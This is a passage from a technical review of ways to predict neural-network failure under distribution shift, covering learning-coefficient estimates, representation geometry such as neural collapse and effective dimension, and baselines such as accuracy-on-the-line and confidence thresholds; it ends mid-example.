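*From Global to Local* (2025) found that the standard sampler can give plausible but inaccurate results when its steps are too large. A variant that adapts the step size for each weight failed completely in the same situation, which is safer because the user notices the failure.

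The estimate also depends on the inverse temperature. Researchers often use values other than 1/ln *n* because the sampler behaves better with them. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe the inverse temperature as setting the resolution. They show that, under reasonable assumptions, estimates for language models are insensitive to the weaker patterns in the data and so describe a simplified version of the training distribution. This may be a drawback for anyone worried about rare inputs, since the relevant patterns could be too weak to affect the estimate.

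Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, note that there is no accepted rule for choosing the temperatures in Watanabe's estimator. Their alternative had less bias and variance in tests on simple statistical models, such as a mixture of two Poisson distributions. But their proven error bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(ln *n*), where *n* is the number of examples. Going from a million examples to a trillion would reduce it by about 30%.

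### Measuring the volume itself

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the size of the neighbourhood at a chosen tolerance instead of how fast it shrinks. Their neighbourhood contains the weights that give predicted probabilities close to the trained network's, usually within a divergence of 0.01. Its "local volume" is the probability that randomly initialised weights would fall inside it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

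Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume by picking random directions from the trained weights, finding how far they can move along each one before the predictions change too much, and combining the distances. In high dimensions, this goes badly wrong unless they correct for the shape of the region. For example, an ellipse with half-axes of 100 and 0.01 has an area of about 3.1. A line from its centre at 45 degrees to the axes meets the edge after only 0.014, and a circle of that radius has an area of 0.0006. Nearly all random directions give similarly small values, and in a large network the estimate can be too low by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring flatter directions, which they identify from records that the Adam optimizer keeps during training. They don't know how close the corrected estimate is to the true volume.

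The test compared two image networks with 3.4 million weights. One was trained normally on CIFAR-10. The other was "poisoned": its training also rewarded it for doing badly on a separate set of images, so it fitted the training data but generalized worse. The poisoned network had the smaller volume. The difference was visible even on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

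A developer would like this kind of warning, but here it required a deliberately poisoned network and a clean twin for comparison. The warning also didn't come early. For much of training the poisoned network had the *larger* volume, and its volume fell below the clean network's at about step 30,000, when the two networks' losses on held-out data were also diverging.

The method needs only about 100 random directions per estimate, which takes far less computation than the sampler, but it does not approximate the same quantity. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance, the volume scaled as the tolerance raised to a power of about half the number of weights, as in a regular model. The local learning coefficient can't exceed that value and in practice is lower. They suggest that the difference comes from comparing predictions instead of losses, or from the way their random starting distribution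 limits the contribution of flat directions.

### Small transformers and grokking

Researchers have also estimated the coefficient repeatedly during training to see whether it changes when a network learns something new. In the toy model that Chen and colleagues studied, the loss fell in steps, and the coefficient rose at each step. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient in small transformers, including a two-layer language model with 3 million weights, and used its changes to divide training into stages. Many of the stages coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour. In these studies, the coefficient changed at the same time as the behaviour, which makes it useful for finding when something changed but not for predicting the change.

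The coefficient might give an earlier signal in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but does badly on held-out data for a long time before its held-out accuracy rises abruptly. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime, such as 53, where 50 + 5 gives 2. They trained each network on only some of the possible sums and estimated the coefficient from those sums alone.

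Averaged over 100 random seeds, the coefficient rose to a peak while held-out accuracy was still poor, then fell as held-out accuracy climbed. Training accuracy stayed constant throughout. However, an estimate of the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, an ordinary measure of sharpness, also peaked before the transition to generalization and then fell, so the coefficient had no clear advantage for forecasting the transition. The two measures diverged only after the networks had learned to generalize, when the coefficient kept falling and the sharpness began to rise.

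Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall in the coefficient as a move from a complex, memorizing solution to a simpler one that generalizes. Their formulas alone don't establish this. For the prime 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the coefficient is at most about 27,000 for the memorizing solution and about 81,000 for the generalizing one, whereas their interpretation requires the generalizing solution to have the lower coefficient. The two figures aren't really comparable, since the first treats half of the network as frozen. The second would also be lower if the trained network effectively used only some of its hidden units, as the paper acknowledges. So they observed the fall, but the theory did not predict its size.

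A fixed threshold wouldn't work because, under the same formula, the coefficient is proportional to the number of hidden units. A network with 512 units would have a coefficient of about 40,000. In the experiments, the final coefficient did rise in proportion to width, yet networks of every width eventually generalized.

Whether a rise in the coefficient is a bad sign also depends on how the loss is changing. In the toy model, the coefficient rose as the network learned, because lowering the loss required a more complex solution. In grokking, the training loss was already close to zero, and the coefficient fell as the network improved.

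### Two rules for matching brackets

None of these experiments tests a distribution shift. The closest test is in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), which reuses the bracket-matching task of Li and colleagues. In this task, counting brackets and checking their nesting give different answers only on strings like `)(`, which the training data exclude.

If two solutions fit the training data perfectly, singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the one with the lower coefficient. The coefficient depends on the data, so changing the data should change the preference. Wang and Murfet call this kind of intervention "patterning", which means working out which training data will produce a desired internal structure.

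They first used the sampler to estimate how each training string affects each solution's coefficient, without retraining any networks. As the sampler moved through weights near those of a trained network, they recorded the loss on a particular string and the loss on the whole dataset. The covariance between the two losses indicates how the coefficient would change if that string became more common. They did this for 30 networks whose behaviour on strings like `)(` they already knew.

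Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, like `(())))`, are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding them should raise the coefficient of the nesting solution. "Almost equal" strings, like `)()())`, have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. Adding them should raise the coefficient of the counting solution. Both rules reject all of these strings, so the labels don't favour either rule.

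Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each kind, re-estimated the coefficients of 15 existing networks on the altered datasets, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Effect on the coefficients | Average accuracy of new networks on strings like `)(` |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rose for nesting networks, hardly changed for counting networks | 0.4% |
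| More "almost equal" strings | Fell for all networks, most for nesting networks | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count, even though no training label had distinguished the rules. The other intervention also moved the networks in the intended direction, but it made the nesting solution simpler, when it was supposed to make the counting solution more complex. Wang and Murfet suspect that the change to the data was too large for their method, which is exact only for very small changes.

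The experiment supports the idea that coefficients measured on familiar data carry information about behaviour on unfamiliar data. It also shows that a low coefficient does not guarantee good behaviour, because the solution favoured after the first intervention fails on `)(`.

The coefficient predicts how a population of training runs will divide between two known rules, but a developer needs to know which rule one finished network has learned. The results suggest a possible test. The developer could estimate the network's coefficient on the original data and again with "almost nested" strings added, and suspect a counting rule if the coefficient hardly changes. But to find the right strings, Wang and Murfet had to start with networks they had already tested on the excluded strings, which nobody could do for a failure they had not thought of.

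The same paper altered the training of a 3-million-weight language model to control its induction heads, parts of the network that continue a repeated phrase by copying what followed it earlier. Giving the relevant tokens no weight in training almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and quadrupling the tokens' weight made the heads form sooner. This is further evidence that measurements from the sampler reflect real internal structure, although the experiment didn't involve any failure.

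### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends Watanabe's theory to this setting by replacing the loss with regret, the amount by which the average reward falls short of the best possible. The proof covers environments in which no single episode can beat the best expected reward from its starting point, such as those with no randomness after the start. Like the original theory, the extension describes an idealized Bayesian learner, not gradient descent.

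They tested its predictions with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the run they illustrate, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the mouse learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top-left corner, but passed through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret dropped sharply and the coefficient rose.

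An agent that heads for the corner does well as long as the cheese is there and fails when somebody moves it. This agent had a lower coefficient than the one that goes to the cheese, so choosing the agent with the lowest coefficient would have meant choosing the one most likely to fail.

The theory gives a rough idea of when a learner will abandon such a shortcut. Suppose that going to the cheese has a coefficient Δλ higher than heading for the corner and a regret Δ*G* lower. The idealized learner switches after about *n*\* episodes, where

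$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*}=\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G}$$

If Δλ is 20 and Δ*G* is 0.01, the switch comes at about 20,000 episodes. If the cheese left the corner only a tenth as often, Δ*G* would be about 0.001 and, with the same Δλ, the switch would come at about 250,000. In the second case, a learner that stopped at 100,000 episodes would have kept the shortcut. Forecasting the switch this way would require the coefficients of both policies, so one would already have to know about the better policy.

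In every run, the coefficient also fell gradually after the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to changes in how the weights represent the policy. A monitor that flagged any change in the coefficient would have raised a false alarm.

These experiments track agents during training and don't use the coefficient to predict how a finished agent will act when the cheese moves. Levine proposes a simpler version of that problem, based on a well-known agent that learned to run right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. The task is to calculate the probability that a small network will go right instead of to the coin, given how often the coin appeared in other places during training. The problem is still open for networks of finite width, even one with two hidden units.

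## Dimension and spread of the network's representations

Norms, sharpness and the local learning coefficient describe a network's weights or the loss around them. Representations are the activations those weights produce from the data. In the next-to-last layer, which may have 512 dimensions, the representations of each class form a cloud of points, also called an object manifold.

The shape of the cloud of cat representations shows how much the network still distinguishes one cat from another. A network that only has to tell cats from trucks can discard those differences, but someone who later reuses it to tell Siamese cats from tabbies needs them. This reuse is a new-class shift, the setting in which these measurements have predicted failure best.

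### Counting dimensions

A cloud in a 512-dimensional space rarely spreads out in all 512 directions. To find out how many it uses, one computes the covariance matrix of the points. Its eigenvalues λ are the variances of the cloud along its main axes. The participation ratio turns them into one number:

$$D_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Four equal variances give a participation ratio of 4. If the variances are 100, 10, 1 and 0.05, the ratio is 111.05² / 10,101, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one axis.

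Numerical rank is a cruder measure. It counts the variances that are at least a thousandth of the largest. In the second example the cutoff is 0.1, so the 100, the 10 and the 1 count equally, the 0.05 is left out, and the rank is 3.

Researchers compute both numbers either for each class separately or for all the images pooled together, and the two methods can give very different results.

### Neural collapse

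Developers often keep training a network after it classifies every training image correctly. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes what can then happen to the network's representations of the images. The representations of each class shrink towards their mean. The class means move as far apart as they can, to the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four). The weights of the final layer line up with the means, and the network in effect assigns each image to the nearest mean.

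*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) explains that a simplex with *K* corners occupies *K* − 1 dimensions. A fully collapsed network with ten classes can therefore be described as both high-dimensional, because its pooled participation ratio is 9, and compact, because no class has any spread of its own.

The usual measure of collapse, NC1, compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, much as the clustering index in the 2020 contest did:

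$$\text{NC1}=\frac1K\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here Σ<sub>W</sub> is the covariance of the points around their class means, Σ<sub>B</sub> is the covariance of the means, and the dagger marks a kind of inverse that ignores directions in which the means barely differ. A low value means strong collapse.

Complete collapse occurs mostly on easy datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that within-class variance is about a ten-thousandth of between-class variance on MNIST, but larger than between-class variance on a subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) looked for collapse in ResNet-50s and BERT models on four standard benchmarks and found no strong evidence of it within the usual number of training steps. In practice, networks differ in how close they are to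 collapse, so the degree of compression is a possible predictor.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, tracked the compression from layer to layer. They attached a linear probe to every layer of a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. By about the seventh layer, a probe for the ten original classes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy but compressed the representations, whose pooled numerical rank fell to roughly the number of classes.

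Masarczyk and colleagues then trained the probes on ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had never seen. Accuracy was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell along with the rank inside the tunnel. The next-to-last layer may therefore be the wrong place to take representations from when reusing a network.

This result depends heavily on the training data. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and compared the next-to-last layer's accuracy on new classes with that of the best layer. If the best layer reaches 60% and the next-to-last reaches 45%, the network retains 75% of the best layer's accuracy. They defined a strong tunnel as retaining less than 80% on average, and 39 of the 64 networks had one. Four had practically no tunnel. Training on more classes did the most to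 prevent tunnels. Data augmentation raised average retention from 64% to 78%, and larger images also helped.

Harun and colleagues found a tunnel in every network they trained on CIFAR images. Of eight popular ImageNet models, only the two ResNet-50s had tunnels, and these were weak. The researchers warn against extending conclusions from small datasets to large ones, and their warning applies to any predictor of failure developed on CIFAR-10.

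Compression also has a benefit. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured collapse at various layers of a 17-layer VGG network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers were better for detecting images that belonged to none of the known classes (a correlation of 0.77) but worse for learning new classes (−0.60). When each class forms a tight cloud, the empty space between clouds makes an unfamiliar image easier to detect. A warning that a network is too compressed would therefore help a developer who plans to reuse it for new classes but mislead one who wants it to reject unfamiliar inputs.

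These studies compare layers of one network, but a developer choosing between finished networks needs to know whether the more compressed network transfers worse. Chou and colleagues set out to test that.

### Effective dimension, radius and utility

The participation ratio treats all variation alike, whether or not it is relevant to telling the classes apart. Chou and colleagues prefer quantities from manifold-capacity theory, a branch of statistical physics that studies how easily a linear classifier can separate whole clouds of points.

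The theory measures ease of separation with a thought experiment in which the clouds of *P* classes are projected onto a randomly chosen space with fewer dimensions. A flat boundary will usually still separate compact, distant clouds after a drastic reduction, but even a mild one will mix clouds that nearly touch. The critical dimension, *N*<sub>crit</sub>, is the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds remain separable at least half the time, so a low value means the classes are easy to separate.

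For each random projection, some points matter more than others, namely those that the boundary has to work around. They play the same role as the support vectors of a support vector machine. The theory calls them anchor points, and computes three quantities from how they vary over many random draws:

- The effective dimension, *D*, is the number of directions in which the anchor points of a class vary.
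- The effective radius, *R*, is the size of that variation relative to the class's centre.
- The effective utility, Ψ, lies between 0 and 1. It falls when a network shrinks its clouds without making them any easier to separate.

Together they determine the critical dimension exactly:

$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}$$

Suppose a network has two classes with *D* = 10, *R* = 0.5 and Ψ = 0.9. Its critical dimension is 20/(0.9 × 5), or about 4.4. A second network with *D* = 5, *R* = 0.82 and the same utility has a critical dimension of 10/(0.9 × 2.5), which is also about 4.4. The two networks separate their classes equally well, but the first network's clouds vary a little in many directions, while the second's vary more in fewer directions. A test on the original classes might not distinguish the networks, so measuring their geometry could provide additional information.

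The formula also explains why utility tracks over-compression. As the clouds shrink to points, *R* goes to zero and 1 + *R*<sup>−2</sup> grows without limit, but Ψ goes to zero at the same rate. So once the clouds are tight enough, shrinking them further no longer improves separability.

According to the formula, a *low* effective dimension makes the original classes easier to separate. The prediction for new classes runs the other way.

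### Networks trained on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues trained several convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with two optimizers, SGD and AdamW. For each combination they tried four learning rates, four weight decay strengths and three random seeds. All the networks fitted at least 99% of the training images, and their test accuracy ranged from 88% to 95%. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its next-to-last layer to classify images from CIFAR-100 or, in two cases, ImageNet. Accuracy on these new classes varied much more than accuracy on CIFAR-10.

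Chou and colleagues computed 18 candidate markers from CIFAR-10 images alone and correlated each with the probe's accuracy, separately in 16 settings (combinations of architecture, optimizer and new dataset). Their conference poster gives the individual correlations, and the table summarizes those for the markers relevant here. A correlation of 1 means that accuracy plotted against the marker forms a rising straight line, and −1 a falling one.

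| Marker, computed on CIFAR-10 | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Settings with at least 0.6, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 | 16 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.94 | 16 |
| Participation ratio, per class | 0.20 | 0.94 | 14 |
| Average distance within classes | 0.35 | 0.92 | 11 |
| Numerical rank, per class | 0.30 | 0.89 | 9 |
| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | 0.38 | 0 |
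| Test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 | 1 |

Effective dimension and utility were the most dependable markers in the table, never falling below 0.62. Networks with more compressed classes did worse on new classes, whatever the architecture. This relation also held when the researchers measured the geometry on training images, so a developer wouldn't need to hold any data back.

The ordinary participation ratio did nearly as well, however, coming within 0.2 of effective dimension in 14 of the 16 settings. It failed badly only on VGG-19 and EfficientNet with AdamW, so using effective dimension helps more in the worst cases than in the typical one.

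Test accuracy was negatively correlated with transfer in nine of the 11 SGD settings and positively correlated in all five AdamW settings. For VGG-19 with SGD the correlation was −0.96, so the networks that did better on CIFAR-10 almost always did worse on CIFAR-100. Test accuracy is therefore informative about performance on new classes, but a developer who didn't know the sign of the correlation would do better to ignore it.

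The experiment doesn't establish how much the marker adds to the hyperparameters as a predictor, a question familiar from the large studies of generalization measures. Within each setting, the networks differ only in learning rate, weight decay and seed. If stronger weight decay both compresses the clouds and hurts transfer, effective dimension might give the developer no information beyond what the hyperparameters already provide. Chou and colleagues did not score the hyperparameters as predictors or compare networks with identical hyperparameters.

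### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

The harder test used PyTorch models that other people had trained. It covered 20 architectures, including RegNetY-1.6GF, each with two sets of weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights are more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues measured effective dimension and utility on ImageNet images for both sets. When one set was higher on both measures by more than the estimation error, they predicted that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They checked the predictions with linear probes on nine other datasets, including images of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

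They report 92 correct predictions out of 126 (73%) using geometry, compared with 37% using the usual rule of thumb of choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy. Readers can use the published table of accuracies to check how much of that improvement is due to the geometry.

The two percentages cover different comparisons. The 73% covers 14 architectures, since 126 is 14 times nine. The 37.22% appears to cover all 20, since it equals 67 out of 180. On the 14 architectures alone, choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right in 40 cases, or 32%, so the geometry's advantage appears slightly larger.

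But 32% is a poor benchmark, because doing the opposite of what that rule recommends would be right about two-thirds of the time. Always choosing v1 would have required no measurement.

| Architectures | Comparisons | Right by dimension and utility | Right by always choosing v1 | Right by ImageNet accuracy (always v2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight RegNets | 72 | 58 | 58 | 14 |
| MobileNet and ResNet-152 | 18 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
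| Wide ResNet | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Three vision transformers | 27 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| **All 14** | **126** | **92 (73%)** | **85 (67%)** | **40 (32%)** |

(One comparison was a tie, so the last two columns don't add up to 126.)

The geometric rule chose v1 for every architecture except the Wide ResNet, so its entire advantage over "always v1" is seven comparisons on that architecture. The markers correctly picked out the one architecture where v2 was better in almost every comparison, but a single architecture is limited evidence. The 126 comparisons are also far from independent, because eight of the 14 architectures belong to the same family.

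The cases where the rule gave no verdict provide somewhat better evidence. If the 37.22% does cover all 20 architectures, v2 must have won exactly half of the comparisons (27 of 54) on the remaining six, so the rule gave no verdict where neither version won more often overall.

The text reports verdicts for 15 architectures, but the table shows 14. The missing one seems to be ResNeXt, which appears in the poster's version of the table with five correct predictions out of nine. Including it gives 97 correct predictions out of 135, or 72%, compared with 90 correct for "always v1".

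For the three vision transformers, the rule was right in only 12 of 27 cases. For these models, Chou and colleagues used v1 for weights in which only the final linear layer was trained on ImageNet and v2 for weights fine-tuned on it throughout, whereas the other architectures' v1 and v2 weights come from an older and a newer training recipe. Fine-tuning lowered the effective dimension of the largest transformer from 9.9 to 8.3 but improved its accuracy on seven of the nine new datasets, so compression evidently doesn't always remove transferable features.

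Label smoothing may explain why v1 wins so often elsewhere. The newer recipes often include it, and it trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the right answer. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan note that label smoothing intensifies neural collapse. If so, the markers detect a change in the recipe that developers could sometimes find in the documentation, though they would still need to know that it matters.

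The geometric rule's accuracy also depends on the new classes. The rule was right for 13 of 14 architectures on flowers and 12 of 14 on cars, but only four of 14 on pets. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a network that specializes in ImageNet's classes retains much of the information needed to classify pets. A measurement made only on the original images can't reflect which new classes the developer has in mind.

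The marker also can't be used to compare different architectures. MobileNet's v1 weights have the highest effective dimension in the table, 13.1. The v2 weights of a large vision transformer have the lowest, 6.5, yet that model beat MobileNet on all nine datasets. No fixed threshold for effective dimension would have predicted which of these models performed better.

Other geometric markers, alone or in pairs, were right in 62% to 76% of the cases where they yielded a prediction. Some pairs were slightly more accurate than dimension and utility. Chou and colleagues say they aimed to show that geometry is a better guide than ImageNet accuracy, not to find the best marker. The least accurate markers would probably have done worse than "always v1", although they didn't all yield predictions for the same architectures.

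All these results are for frozen networks. When the researchers fine-tuned every weight on flowers or cars, v1 and v2 ended at similar accuracy, and v1 only sometimes learned faster at the start. A developer with enough data to fine-tune the whole network has little reason to measure the geometry.

### Corrupted images and shortcuts

The markers' success did not extend to corrupted images of the original classes, where ordinary test accuracy remained the best predictor. Chou and colleagues also found that the geometric patterns differed between corruptions.

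The poster suggests that low dimension and utility mean that a network relies on a small set of features, as when it recognizes cows by the grass around them. This interpretation fits poorly with the results. Relying on grass causes failures under a same-label shift, such as when a cow appears on a beach, but the markers lost their predictive power under that kind of shift. Corruptions are a poor test of the idea, though, because fog and noise don't separate cows from grass. Images in which the usual background has changed would be a fairer test. The poster leaves a rigorous connection between compression and shortcuts to future work.

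### Compact classes and good test accuracy

Other research associates compact representations with better performance. Chou and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ansuini and colleagues, which found that image classifiers with lower-dimensional representations in the final layer tended to have higher test accuracy. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) reports a correlation between within-class variance and test accuracy in networks that classify textures, and treats low variance as desirable.

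*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), however, argues that collapse is mainly a by-product of optimization. In many of its experiments, the representations of training images collapsed reliably but those of test images did not. More collapse on the training images sometimes went with worse results on ordinary test data as well as on new tasks.

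The largest recent comparison seems at first to contradict the case for compactness. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers with accuracies from 58% to 86%. Models with a higher dimension in their final representations were more accurate. After controlling for the number of weights, the correlation was 0.67 with geometry from ImageNet images and 0.75 with geometry from CIFAR-10 images. (Yadav calls the second result transfer, but describes no classifier for CIFAR-10's classes, so it isn't clear that it involves accuracy on new classes at all.)

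Yadav's "effective dimension" is the participation ratio of all images pooled together, regardless of class, which differs from the effective dimension in manifold-capacity theory. The pooled ratio mostly reflects how the class means are arranged. A network that spreads the means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes over more directions can tell more of them apart while keeping each class compact.

Yadav also found that more accurate models compressed their representations more between the first and last layers, with a correlation of −0.65 between accuracy and the logarithm of the ratio of the two layers' dimensions. These models can still have a higher final dimension if they start with a higher one. For example, a model that goes from 200 dimensions to 20 compresses more than one that goes from 50 to 10, but ends with more dimensions.

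For text, the correlation was reversed. Among eight language models fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative, a *lower* pooled dimension went with higher accuracy (correlation −0.96). The best model had a dimension of 1.3 and the worst 4.4. Yadav attributes such differences to architecture and training objective, but the number of classes may explain this one. Two fully collapsed classes occupy one dimension, so the best model was close to collapse and the worst was far from it. Three collapsed classes occupy two dimensions, and the best of four models on a three-class task had a dimension of 1.9. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, which would occupy nine dimensions if fully collapsed. The eleven image networks trained on it had dimensions from 1.9 to 4.2, and the more accurate ones had higher dimensions, closer to nine.

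Yadav's results don't all fit this account. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has a dimension of 4.1 and an accuracy of 94.4% in one experiment, but 9.8 and 86.8% in another. The second network's dimension is much closer to 9, but the network is less accurate. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither this account nor the original correlation for those networks deserves much confidence.

### How both findings can hold

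An experiment by Yadav suggests how a network can be better for one purpose and worse for another. Yadav kept only the leading directions of variation, out of 512, in the final representations of the second ResNet-18.

| Directions kept | Change in accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 48 | −0.03 points |
| 16 | −0.02 points |
| 9 | −0.05 points |
| 8 | −3.02 points |
| 7 | −5.18 points |

Classifying the original ten classes needed nine directions, as expected if the ten class means occupy nine dimensions. Yadav concludes that the other 503 directions, which were not needed, are noise, but the test used only the original classes. If some of those directions encode fur colour or ear shape, they could be essential for distinguishing cat breeds even though they don't help distinguish cats from trucks. In a fully collapsed network, every cat maps to the same point, so no probe could separate the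 breeds.

So a network with compact representations can be accurate on the original classes, while a less compact network with the same accuracy does better on new ones. The studies also compare different sets of models. Yadav's models differ in architecture and by 28 points in accuracy, so the pooled dimension partly separates good models from mediocre ones. Chou and colleagues compared fairly good networks, one architecture at a time.

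Some variation within a class is harmful, even for new classes. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) studies models that learn without labels and then have to recognize new classes from a handful of examples. These models do better when examples of the same class vary little along the directions that separate the new classes, while variation along other directions does no damage. Counting dimensions can't distinguish harmful variation from harmless variation without some knowledge of the new task.

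The clearest example is untrained networks, whose clouds have a very high dimension and which, as Chou and colleagues acknowledge, generalize badly. Random weights mix the pixels without identifying what they depict, so differences in lighting, position and background still spread each class in many directions. In the VGG network of Masarczyk and colleagues, the rank of the deeper layers started high and fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps. Networks begin learning to classify by discarding variation, and discarding more of it becomes harmful only later.

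Adding noise raises the dimension too. When Yadav added random noise to the final representations of the ResNet-18, the pooled dimension rose from 9.8 to 229 and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. In a DenseNet, the same level of noise raised the dimension by 666 and lowered accuracy by 76 points. Yadav takes this as evidence that the geometry causes the loss of accuracy, but noise would damage a classifier whatever its effect on the dimension.

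Chou and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to networks that have already learned the original task about equally well. A developer would have to check test accuracy first and use effective dimension only to choose among the networks that pass.

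## Rival predictors: held-out accuracy, confidence and agreement between models

Anyone who uses effective dimension has already counted the network's errors on held-out data, which takes minutes. A developer with unlabelled images from the setting where the network will be used can also check how confident the network is on them, or how often several networks agree. An internal measurement is worth computing only if it adds information that these checks don't provide.

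### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, on held-out data against their accuracy on data from another source. For most pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

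The line is straight only after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 69.1% becomes 0.5, 84.1% becomes 1, 93.3% becomes 1.5 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose two reference networks score 84.1% and 97.7% on familiar data, and 69.1% and 93.3% on new data. Each loses 0.5 in probit units, so a third network that scores 93.3% on familiar data should get 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 on the new data, or 84.1%.

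The table gives R², the share of the variance that a line explains, for some of the pairs.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A re-collected test set (CIFAR-10.1) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A re-collected test set (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
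| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam), pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

When the fit is this close, held-out accuracy ranks the models well, and an internal measurement can explain little more. But the models in these plots vary widely in accuracy, whereas a developer usually chooses among a few good networks with nearly equal scores. With an R² of 0.99, a model's typical distance from the line is a tenth of the spread among all the models. If that spread is 0.5 probit units, networks with an expected accuracy of 84% will typically land about 1.2 points above or below it. Networks with equal held-out scores have the same expected accuracy, so they differ only by these deviations from the line.

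Fitting the line also requires testing at least a few reference networks on labelled data from the new source. Without those labels, a developer can only assume that the line slopes upward and rank networks by held-out accuracy.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

The pattern did not hold for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Miller and colleagues also found weaker trends for some artificial corruptions, such as Gaussian noise.

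The correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift can even be negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels combined with nuisance features, meaning details unrelated to the class, can be enough to cause this. A model that memorizes wrong labels has to use such details, and they may do little harm until a shift changes them. Shortcuts can have the same effect by crowding out the more complex features that carry the real signal. The proof, which covers linear classifiers, gives a lower limit on their error under shift. When the correlation is negative, a developer who picks the network with the best held-out score will tend to pick one of the worst under shift. Chou and colleagues found such a negative correlation for test accuracy in many of their experiments on new classes.

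The standard benchmarks may make the upward line look more common than it is. Seven of the ten pairs in Miller and colleagues' main table use re-collected, similar or corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and none was designed to break a shortcut. The line also held for satellite images, so it is not just an artefact of these benchmarks, but the seven pairs give little reason to expect it where a shortcut stops working.

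### Thresholded confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen class. Its average confidence on new images is a crude estimate of its accuracy, and is usually too high because networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this with a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of held-out images below it equals the network's error rate on those images. The predicted error on the new data is the share of new images below the same threshold.

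Suppose a network classifies eight of ten held-out images correctly, with these confidences:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.64, 0.55

A threshold of 0.7 leaves two images below it, which matches the two errors. (The errors need not be on those two images.) On ten unlabelled images from the place of use, the confidences are:

0.96, 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.73, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.54, 0.51

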